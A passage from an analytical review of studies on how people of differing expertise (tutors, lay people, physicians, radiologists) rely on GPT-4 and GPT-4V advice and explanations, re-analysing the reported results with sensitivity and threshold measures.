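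The top row shows that both groups' judgements separated GPT-4's right labels from its wrong ones better before they saw the labels than after. Seeing the labels seems to have replaced some of their own judgement. Accuracy still rose, because GPT-4's labels were right more often than the participants were. Berger and colleagues tested a way to keep people's judgements independent, in which one person decides without seeing the AI's answer and a second person breaks the tie if the first person and the AI disagree. In all ten of their datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

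The thresholds also suggest that the tutors responded to the AI differently from the non-tutors. The groups' values of c were only 0.07 apart without the AI and 0.32 apart with it. If the tutors had simply judged praise differently, the larger gap should have appeared without the AI too.

The match in sensitivity is less certain. Given the spread of individual scores, the difference in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.25, which is large compared with d′ values of 0.4, so the tutors could be somewhat better or worse judges than the non-tutors. Tutors also varied more than non-tutors, and averaging over people with different thresholds makes a group's d′ look lower than a typical member's, though probably not by much here.

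The mix of responses causes a more serious problem. Three of GPT-4's four errors in each set were effective praise that it called ineffective. Someone who called every response effective would agree with 10 of the 16 right labels and only one of the four wrong ones, giving a d′ of about 1 with no skill. A reader who was harsh about praise would look less sensitive than they were, so if tutors hold praise to a higher standard, their judgement could be better than their d′ suggests. Separate results for effective and ineffective praise would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues report only the combined rates.

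It is also unclear where all the wrong labels came from. Going by its accuracy figures, this version of GPT-4 rejected about seven effective responses and approved about 18 ineffective ones in the whole collection. Yet each participant saw 12 wrong rejections across the four AI interfaces. Either some responses appeared more than once, or GPT-4 did not make all of the errors on its own. If the researchers produced some errors specially, the explanations for them might be more or less convincing than those GPT-4 usually gives for its mistakes.

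### When deference pays

The non-tutors accepted 7.3 percentage points more of GPT-4's right labels than the tutors did, and 10.0 points more of its wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the gains and losses from this extra deference cancel out when:

7.3p = 10.0(1 − p)

p = 10.0/17.3 = 0.58

The non-tutors do better than the tutors whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time. The formula for assisted accuracy gives each group's expected score at other levels of model accuracy, assuming that the rates at which people accept right and wrong labels don't change.

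| Model accuracy | Tutors' score | Non-tutors' score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| 58% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 80% (as in the experiment) | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| 88% (GPT-4 on all the responses) | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.8% |

If the model were right 95% of the time, the non-tutors' lead would grow from about four points to more than six. Both groups would still do much worse than the model alone. In practice, people might accept more of the model's answers as they saw fewer mistakes, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

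The non-tutors were also too sceptical if accuracy is the only goal. With a d′ of about 0.4 and a model that is right 80% of the time, the best threshold is about −3.4, which means accepting almost every label. Anyone who did so would have scored 80%, more than either group averaged with any interface. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) compares participants with an AI that is right 88% of the time, but the labels they saw were right only 80% of the time, so 80% is the fairer benchmark.

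A model may never reach 95% on this task, because experts disagree about what counts as effective praise. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), two expert researchers coded praise in transcripts of real tutoring and agreed on its quality only 78% of the time. On Chen and colleagues' responses, two versions of the newer GPT-4o were right about 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the older GPT-4, and a majority vote of three models reached only 89%.

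### Whether the tutors knew more

Chen argues that experts' deep knowledge of the subject leads them to override the AI even when it is more accurate. That explanation requires the tutors to know more about the task than the non-tutors. But without AI, the tutors scored 69.6% and the non-tutors 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did much better than the 65% a person would get by calling every response effective.

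The accuracy results also support an effect of expertise on the use of AI less strongly than Chen's later account suggests. Chen writes that novices outperformed experts when AI was present (p = 0.021), but in the original paper that figure is for the overall difference between the groups, with and without AI. A separate test found no significant difference in how much AI help benefited each group (p = 0.34). The evidence that the groups treated the AI differently comes from the two kinds of error, where the gaps are clearer.

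The non-tutors were lay people, but the training module had just taught them the rules for this one task, which may have removed much of the tutors' advantage. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) cites gains of about 20% from short lessons on tutoring skills, including praise. Tutors may have less to learn from such lessons. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, Thomas, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) gave a lesson on praise to 70 undergraduates who worked as tutors, and their average score rose from 86% to 93%. Chen and colleagues did not test participants before the module, so the initial gap between the groups is unknown.

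The tutors were also young for experts, with an average age of 22 and none older than 29, while the non-tutors averaged 39 and ranged from 23 to 73. A larger share of the tutors were women. Age, experience with paid online tasks or attitudes to AI could explain the difference in scepticism as well as professional training could. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts may have felt confident in their own expertise, but the study measured accuracy, time and reliance, not confidence.

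Some of the tutors' "wrong" rejections may have been reasonable disagreements. In their transcript study, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues counted a string of compliments that included "great work" as effective because "work" implied effort, but counted a similar string with "awesome job" as ineffective because "job" implied the outcome. A tutor who considered both phrases empty would lose a point for rejecting the first. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, senior tutors set the correct answers. This should have favoured people with tutoring experience, but the tutors had no advantage.

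The tutors' behaviour fits part of the definition of overcorrection, because they rejected more sound advice than the non-tutors did and their unaided scores did not justify the extra caution. But their unaided judgement was no better than the non-tutors', so the experiment is better evidence that people can be more sceptical without being more skilled than that experts overcorrect. It cannot show what happens when specialists know more than lay readers, as in skin diagnosis, where the results were different.

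## Skin diagnosis by the public, medical students and primary care physicians

Primary care physicians know far more about skin disease than the public does, so the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues test the effect of expertise better than the tutoring study, where the tutors had no clear advantage in skill. Lay participants' accuracy fell a lot when a language model explained the AI's wrong answer, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects people from persuasive but wrong explanations. That may be true, but the physicians got so few cases right on their own that their scores had little room to fall.

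*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, announced the study in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, where Xu gives the same two main results for lay people: a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

### Three groups and two tasks

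The first experiment had 623 participants without medical training, recruited through Prolific and Facebook groups. Each person took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, answered two practice questions, and then judged 12 photographs from a set that was half melanomas and half ordinary moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students each looked at 12 photographs and typed their top three diagnoses. The physicians had six years of experience on average. Most photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a common eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer that can look like eczema). The text box suggested names from a list of 445 diseases. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, so each person saw two or three wrong predictions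 on average.

Xu and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of help. One showed only the AI's prediction and its level of confidence. The other three each added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation.

GPT-4V wrote these explanations to justify the image classifier's label, whether the label was right or wrong. The prompt told GPT-4V to list only signs it was certain of, in short bullet points, and to say nothing else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

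The experiments also varied when people saw the AI's answer. In the human-first version, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then answered again. In the AI-first version, they saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered their own while the AI's was hidden.

Because the public and the physicians did different tasks, a difference between their results may not come from expertise. The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so comparing those two groups gives better evidence about the effect of expertise.

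### How the public responded

AI help raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help, with estimates of sensitivity and threshold.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 0.92 | −0.35 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
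| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 0.92 | −0.50 |

Xu and colleagues do not report d′ or c. The estimates assume that people working alone were right 69.7% of the time, whether or not the AI got the photograph right. On that assumption, people given GPT-4V's explanation accepted 69.7 + 13.4 = 83.1% of the AI's right predictions and 30.3 + 21.1 = 51.4% of its wrong ones.

Sensitivity is almost identical for all four kinds of help, but the threshold is clearly lowest with GPT-4V's text. The text seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Written reasoning had a similar effect on tutors and non-tutors who judged praise. If the photographs that misled the AI were also harder for people, who got only 55% of them right on their own, d′ would fall but remain about equal, at 0.64 for the bare prediction and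 0.67 for GPT-4V's text.

There is moderate evidence that text has a stronger effect than a bare prediction. Text produced a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant by itself. The gap between the two effects was 11.3 points wider with text than with a bare prediction (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Text did not differ significantly from heat maps or similar photographs, whether the AI was right or wrong.

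GPT-4V's explanations still produced the highest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right with probability p, where:

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

p = 6.5/11.3 = 0.58

So the text helps lay people on average whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than worrying about a harmless mole. Across all kinds of help, the AI made people 11.1 points more accurate on ordinary moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas.

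When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V's text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them. A doctor might find it harder to correct a patient with this misplaced confidence.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the text persuades readers because naming a feature, such as an irregular border, can change what they see in an ambiguous picture. A heat map highlights part of the mole without naming what to look for there. The researchers also suggest that the text persuades because it reads as a fluent, complete story about the diagnosis, but this explanation fits the materials less well because their prompt asked for brief bullet points, which leave little room for a story.

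### Poor and vague explanations

Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as poor if the three dermatologists' average score for correctness or usefulness was below 3 out of 5. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 11 points more from poor text than from poor heat maps, and about 9 points more than from poor sets of similar photographs. For explanations the dermatologists rated well, the differences were small and not significant.

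Poor explanations don't seem to have made lay readers trust GPT-4V less. When the AI was right, the study's statistical model implies that they gained about 10 points more from its poor explanations than from its good ones, although the preprint does not report a test of that difference. Zewe makes the stronger claim that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

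The dermatologists' ratings measure vagueness only indirectly. A generic explanation would probably score low on usefulness, but an explanation could also score low because it was wrong. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Such claims may be persuasive because they are easy to confirm. A lay reader looking for an irregular border can find some irregularity on many moles.

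The good and poor explanations also came with different photographs. GPT-4V may have written vaguer explanations for subtle cases, which lay people would find harder to diagnose on their own, so a correct label could help them more. To show that vagueness itself persuades people, an experiment would need to pair the same photograph and label with both a specific and a vague explanation.

When the AI was wrong, well-rated explanations could do more harm. Lay people lost 12 points more with well-rated text than with well-rated heat maps (95% confidence interval 1 to 23). For poorly rated explanations, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. The dermatologists scored correctness by how accurately an explanation described the photograph, so an explanation could score high and still support the wrong label. Quality ratings therefore don't measure how safe an explanation is for a lay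 reader.

### How the physicians responded

Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their top three was right in 16.1%. They had only a photograph, with no physical examination or medical history. With AI help, their accuracy rose to about 33% for the first choice and about 60% for the top three. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Kind of help | Gain in first-choice accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Gain in top-three accuracy |
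|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | 48.8 |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | 43.8 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | 17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | 36.9 |

GPT-4V's text helped the public most and the physicians least. For the physicians, text was 8.1 points worse than a prediction alone, but this difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. When the AI was wrong, no kind of help changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about two points, and none of those changes was significant.

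GPT-4V's text did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, raising the correlation from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers. The reported correlation and p-value imply that only about 26 physicians were in the text group, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation also appears to compare different physicians. If so, it shows that the more accurate physicians were more confident, but not that each physician was more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

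### Did the physicians overcorrect?

The direction of the results fits overcorrection. When the AI was right, the physicians gained 10.0 points less from GPT-4V's text than from a prediction alone, but the confidence interval runs from 22.1 points less to 2.1 points more. The data are therefore compatible with either a large penalty for text or no penalty.

Even if the penalty is real, it may reflect reasonable doubt rather than overcorrection. GPT-4V sometimes gave poor reasons for a correct diagnosis, and a physician who noticed this had some grounds to doubt it. If that fully explained the penalty, the penalty should disappear when the reasons were good. But Xu and colleagues say that text was the least helpful method regardless of the quality of the explanation, which is weak evidence for a general wariness of text.

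In one highly significant comparison by explanation quality, the physicians gained 60 points less from text than from heat maps when the AI was right and the explanations were well rated. That difference is nearly three times their average gain from AI help, and its confidence interval runs from 29 to 91 points. Such an extreme and imprecise figure probably comes from a small number of well-rated heat maps, so it is weak evidence about text in general.

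There is stronger evidence that the physicians underused the AI, whichever kind of help they received. A physician who always listed the AI's diagnosis first would have scored about 79%, but the physicians averaged 33%. Their top-three accuracy rose by twice as much as their first-choice accuracy, so they often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. Doctors normally treat a suggestion that needs checking this way, but it looks like rejection when only the first choice counts.

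The physicians' caution may also have been reasonable given what they knew. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but in broader testing its average accuracy on the main diseases was only about 48%. Trusting the AI more would have raised the physicians' scores in this experiment, but that would not make it wise to trust the same tool in a clinic.

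### Physicians and medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues use "deferential" for participants who gave a wrong answer on every case that the AI got wrong.

Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than medical students to be deferential (p = 0.037). The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13.0 points, so the difference could be substantial or almost nothing. People with more knowledge of skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than people with less (interval 2.2 to 12.4). Both estimates come from one statistical model that also includes years of experience, so the 6.7 points is the difference between physicians and students with the same skin knowledge and experience. The total difference is larger if physicians also know more about skin disease.

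This comparison combines all four kinds of help and has no separate estimate for GPT-4V's text. It is relevant to whether physicians rely on AI less than students do, but it can't show that physicians are better at resisting written reasoning.

Columbia DBMI says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the estimates for years of experience show no steady trend. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16.4 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. The difference was 4.0 points for people with five to ten years and 3.1 points for those with more than 20, and neither was significant. Few participants had more than 20 years of experience, so that estimate is especially imprecise.

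General reasoning habits may matter as much as medical training. Participants answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as: if ten printers take ten seconds to print ten pages, how long do 50 printers take to print 50 pages? Each additional point on this test was associated with a 4.4 percentage point lower chance of being deferential. If each puzzle was worth one point, participants who solved all three were about 13 percentage points less likely to be deferential than those who solved none, roughly twice the difference between students and physicians.

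### Testing the claim of resilience

The physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, which creates a floor effect because it could fall far less than the public's, which started near 70%. Wrong predictions with GPT-4V's text lowered the public's accuracy by 21.1 points, or about 30% of its starting level. The same proportional drop would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points.

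The experiment was not precise enough to detect a loss that small. When the AI was wrong, the estimated difference between text and a bare prediction for the physicians had a margin of error of about 12 points, which is larger than their unaided score.

First-choice accuracy can also miss cases where physicians follow the AI's bad advice, which is the behaviour Xu and colleagues want to measure. For example, a physician might first mistake eczema for psoriasis, then see the AI wrongly call it Lyme disease and change the answer to Lyme disease. Both answers are wrong, so the score stays the same. This cannot happen in the public's task, where there is only one wrong answer. A direct test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

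The measure of deference has a similar problem. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time misses any one case with a probability of 88.5%. The probability of missing two cases where the AI is wrong, with no influence from the AI at all, is:

0.885 × 0.885 = 0.78

So about 78% of such physicians would count as deferential even if they had never seen the AI's advice. The calculation assumes that the two cases are independent and as hard as the other cases. The table gives this probability for other levels of unaided accuracy.

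| Unaided accuracy | Misses both of two AI-wrong cases | Misses all of three AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% |
| 7.8% | 85% | 78% |
| 11.5% (physicians) | 78% | 69% |
| 69.7% (the public) | 9% | 3% |

The real figure for physicians could be higher or lower. Differences in skill would raise it, because weak physicians would miss almost everything and a few strong ones would give most of the right answers. It would also be higher if the cases that misled the AI were harder for people. It would be lower if people did better than the AI on atypical cases, as Xu and colleagues found they sometimes did.

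This weakens the comparison between students and physicians. If the students' unaided accuracy were 7.8% instead of 11.5%, 85% of them would miss both cases by chance, compared with 78% of the physicians. That difference is as large as the 6.7-point difference in the study, and it would appear even if the AI had no influence on anyone. The statistical model adjusts for skin knowledge and experience but not for each person's unaided accuracy, so it may not remove this effect.

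Deferential lay people had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others, and among physicians the gap was about 19 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. But some link between low skill and "deference" would appear even without AI, because a more skilled person is more likely to solve at least one of the cases the AI gets wrong, and a single right answer is enough to avoid the label.

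A better measure would account for what each person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, describes one such approach. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's answer when its advice is right. Neither measure counts cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong.

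Even with this approach, we would learn little about how well the physicians resist bad advice. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 wrong AI predictions, and unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so a typical physician would have only about 0.3 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. A hundred physicians would provide about 29 such cases, divided among four kinds of help. A convincing test needs cases that physicians can often diagnose correctly by themselves, so that bad advice could make them abandon a correct answer.

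### Seeing the AI's answer first

The physicians seemed more vulnerable when they saw GPT-4V's explanation before making a diagnosis. The share who were deferential was 19.0 points higher in the AI-first version than in the human-first version, the largest increase for any kind of help. Xu and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

Physicians were randomly assigned to a version, so unaided skill cannot easily explain this difference, as it could in the comparison with students. But the groups were small. The eight combinations of order and kind of help had about 19 physicians each on average, so 19 points corresponds to about four people. After adjustment for other differences, the increase was 12.1 points and no longer significant (confidence interval −4.4 to 28.6 points).

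When the AI gave a prediction without an explanation, the order made almost no difference to the physicians' deference. This would be expected if the explanation shaped how they saw the case, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the order matters more for text explanations. The share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first version, but the increase was not significant for any kind of help.

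Columbia DBMI calls the order effect a weak point in clinicians' resilience, which is a stronger claim than these results support. People's final answers were also about equally accurate overall in both versions. Still, Xu and colleagues' advice to let doctors commit to a diagnosis first seems sensible, since doing so did not detectably reduce accuracy and may prevent some errors. It also records the doctor's own opinion, which makes any influence from the AI easier to measure.

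### Expertise as a check on the explanation

Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced person the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". This is a plausible explanation for why GPT-4V's remark about an asymmetrical mole might convince a lay reader but not a dermatologist. The order effect, if it is real, also fits Xu's account, because physicians who see the AI's answer first have not yet formed an opinion to check it against.

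In Zewe's article, Xu adds that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind. In this experiment, however, the physicians' first choice was wrong almost nine times out of ten. Rejecting the AI whenever it disagreed with that choice would have meant rejecting mostly good advice. Physicians who did this would look resilient when the AI was wrong and gain less when it was right, as happened here, even if they had no ability to spot bad reasoning.

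But physicians may know enough to reject a diagnosis even when they can't supply the right one. A physician who doesn't recognise a rash might still see that it lacks the features of Lyme disease, reject the AI's suggestion and then name another wrong disease. The physician would have judged the explanation well but received no credit in the scoring, so the floor effect could hide skill as well as harm.

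Xu and colleagues recorded the diagnoses that physicians and students typed before and after seeing the AI's prediction. We could use these records to count how often each group switched to the AI's right and wrong diagnoses, then estimate d′ and c from those acceptance rates. These two measures would separate good judgement from a general reluctance to switch far better than accuracy does.

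## Doctors of different seniority given the same model advice

Junior and senior radiologists can read the same case, see the same advice and answer the same question, so a difference between them can't come from the wording or the task. The dermatology comparison of physicians with medical students also had this advantage, although its measure of deference depended heavily on participants' unaided skill.

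Studies within one profession cover only part of the range of expertise. First-year radiology residents are qualified doctors in specialist training who know the anatomy and the vocabulary, so even the juniors are not lay readers. Researchers also can't assign seniority at random. Senior doctors are older, were trained in a different period and may think differently about AI. They also know more of the answers already, and may reject a wrong suggestion simply because they know the right one.

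### Wrong suggestions without reasoning

*Automation bias in mammography* (2023), the best-known study of seniority and AI advice, examines automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating but no reasoning. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

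Wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for readers with moderate experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. The most experienced group's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points, a drop about 40% smaller than the least experienced group's.

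A more recent simulation found much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, given as a percentage with a short interpretation but no reasoning. Every case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one.

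Early-stage residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The table adds approximate sensitivity and threshold values for both studies. These values somewhat overstate overreliance because every wrong answer given after wrong advice is counted as acceptance of that advice.

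| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 | −0.84 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 | −0.78 |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 | −0.52 |
| Residents, early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 2.56 | −0.04 |

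In both studies, more senior doctors were better at telling right advice from wrong. The least experienced radiologists appear to have accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often. Senior doctors were also stricter about accepting advice. But senior readers did no worse when the advice was right, so there is no sign of overcorrection here.

These values can't show whether senior doctors judged the advice well or already knew the answer. An advanced resident who ignored the AI and was right 90% of the time would produce almost the same values, and neither study reports how the same doctors did without advice. However, the residents' confidence ratings for each estimate suggest that they looked at the advice. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents.

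The two studies probably found different amounts of protection because their tasks differed. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study interpreted real images, in which neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. The residents read descriptions that already named the findings, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. Someone who has learned what those findings imply can easily spot such a large error. But when residents put a case with a wrong estimate in the right BI-RADS group, they chose, 19.4% of the time, the management that the estimate implied.

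### What the odds ratio of 0.09 measures

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that advanced residents' odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of early-stage residents' odds (odds ratio 0.09). The 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.28 in the abstract and 0.03 to 0.30 in the results table. The difference is large with either interval, but each group had only ten residents.

The odds ratio of 0.09 also reflects a difference in skill unrelated to wrong advice. Even when the estimate was sound, early-stage residents chose the wrong management in 22.7% of cases, compared with 9.3% for advanced residents. Wrong estimates multiplied the odds of an error by about 4.1 for early-stage residents and 1.2 for advanced residents. By this calculation, the effect of wrong advice was about 3.5 times as large for early-stage residents, far less than the elevenfold difference the odds ratio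 implies.

That figure of 3.5 is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 1 to 13. The contrast is clearer in percentage points. Early-stage residents lost 32.0 points and advanced residents lost 1.3, a difference of about 31 points with a margin of error of about 18. Both calculations treat the 300 answers as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. The study also can't separate the effects of years of training and the breast-imaging rotation, because all the advanced residents had both.

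Two other studies found no clear effect of seniority. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not significant. The radiographers included recent graduates, who may differ little from final-year students. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared how help from language models changed the accuracy of intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but the study had only 42 doctors and excluded junior ones.

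### Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of the explanation matters to specialists. The 101 American radiologists in the study had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two scans.

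The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 had no model support. Another 24 saw GPT-4's standard output, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third group of 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diseases with a short reason for each. The last 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation, in which GPT-4 gave one diagnosis and explained it step by step. GPT-4 wrote this explanation for the reader when prompted, so it is not the long private trace of a reasoning model. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

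In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was eye melanoma that had spread. The step-by-step explanation reached it by linking the long blindness to a slow-growing tumour in the eye. The differential diagnosis put metastatic carcinoma first and did not list melanoma.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges cover correct and flawed explanations, which the researchers analysed separately.

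| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Right diagnoses adopted | Wrong diagnoses adopted | Gain in accuracy over no support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

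Only the step-by-step explanation clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with it than with the standard output (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3). Length does not explain the second difference, because the differential diagnoses were slightly longer, averaging 209 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations.

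The differential diagnosis did badly because radiologists usually adopted its first choice even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diseases looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. In the eye case, the list did not include the correct diagnosis. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting than others.

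### Why the step-by-step explanation may have helped

Radiologists did not adopt fewer wrong diagnoses with the model's step-by-step reasoning than with its standard output. This counts against Spitzer and colleagues' proposal that the reasoning helped radiologists check the model's answer, so that they could follow sound advice and override flawed advice.

The reported percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists adopted 88.9% of right diagnoses and 28.3% of wrong ones with the standard output, and 92.4% and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. That gives d′ = 1.79 and c = −0.32 for the standard output, and d′ = 1.94 and c = −0.46 for step-by-step reasoning. The differences in d′ and c are small, and the rates for wrong diagnoses come from only five cases with the standard output and four with step-by-step reasoning.

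These figures also show where the extra accuracy came from. In the formula for assisted accuracy, the first term, pH, is the share of correct answers that come from adopting a right diagnosis:

standard output: 75% × 88.9% = 66.7%

step-by-step: 80% × 92.4% = 73.9%

The difference is 7.2 points, which is the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from cases GPT-4 got right. If GPT-4 had been equally accurate in both formats, the higher adoption rate would have added only about three points.

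Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, doctors' odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, doctors' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard output, and the effect of reasoning was no longer statistically significant. The researchers note that this second test excludes the cases where support made the most difference.

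The reasoning itself may still help a little, because recognising a good argument can be easier than producing one. A radiologist might see the masses in the eye and liver without connecting them to the old blindness, then recognise melanoma after reading an explanation of the link. Specialist knowledge would then help the radiologist confirm a right answer, even if it did little to help them spot a wrong one. A lay reader could follow the same explanation but would not know whether eye melanoma tends to spread to the liver.

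The radiologists do not seem to have penalised bad reasoning when the diagnosis was right. They adopted 90.8% of correct diagnoses that came with a correct step-by-step explanation and 94.0% of those that came with a flawed one. They may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons. With the standard output, adoption was nine percentage points lower when the explanation was flawed, but the correct and flawed explanations came from different cases.

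### Experience among the radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues split the radiologists into 46 with less than 12 years of experience and 53 with 12 or more. They describe the benefits of step-by-step reasoning as largely consistent across levels of experience. Each group had about a dozen people per format, so only a very large difference would have been detectable. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the less experienced group adopted more wrong diagnoses.

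Results by specialisation were similar. The 66 radiologists with a subspecialty were 13.0 points more accurate on cases in their own area with step-by-step reasoning than with no support (p = 0.003), and 7.9 points more accurate with the standard output than with no support (p = 0.057). Among the 57 general radiologists, who answered all the cases, the advantage of reasoning over the standard output was borderline significant (p = 0.0504). The groups overlapped because participants could select more than one area. The results give no reason to think that more specialised radiologists benefit less from written reasoning, which is some evidence against a general dislike of it.

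### Deliberate errors shown to AI-trained physicians

Training in AI, rather than clinical experience, could also help doctors learn to resist bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

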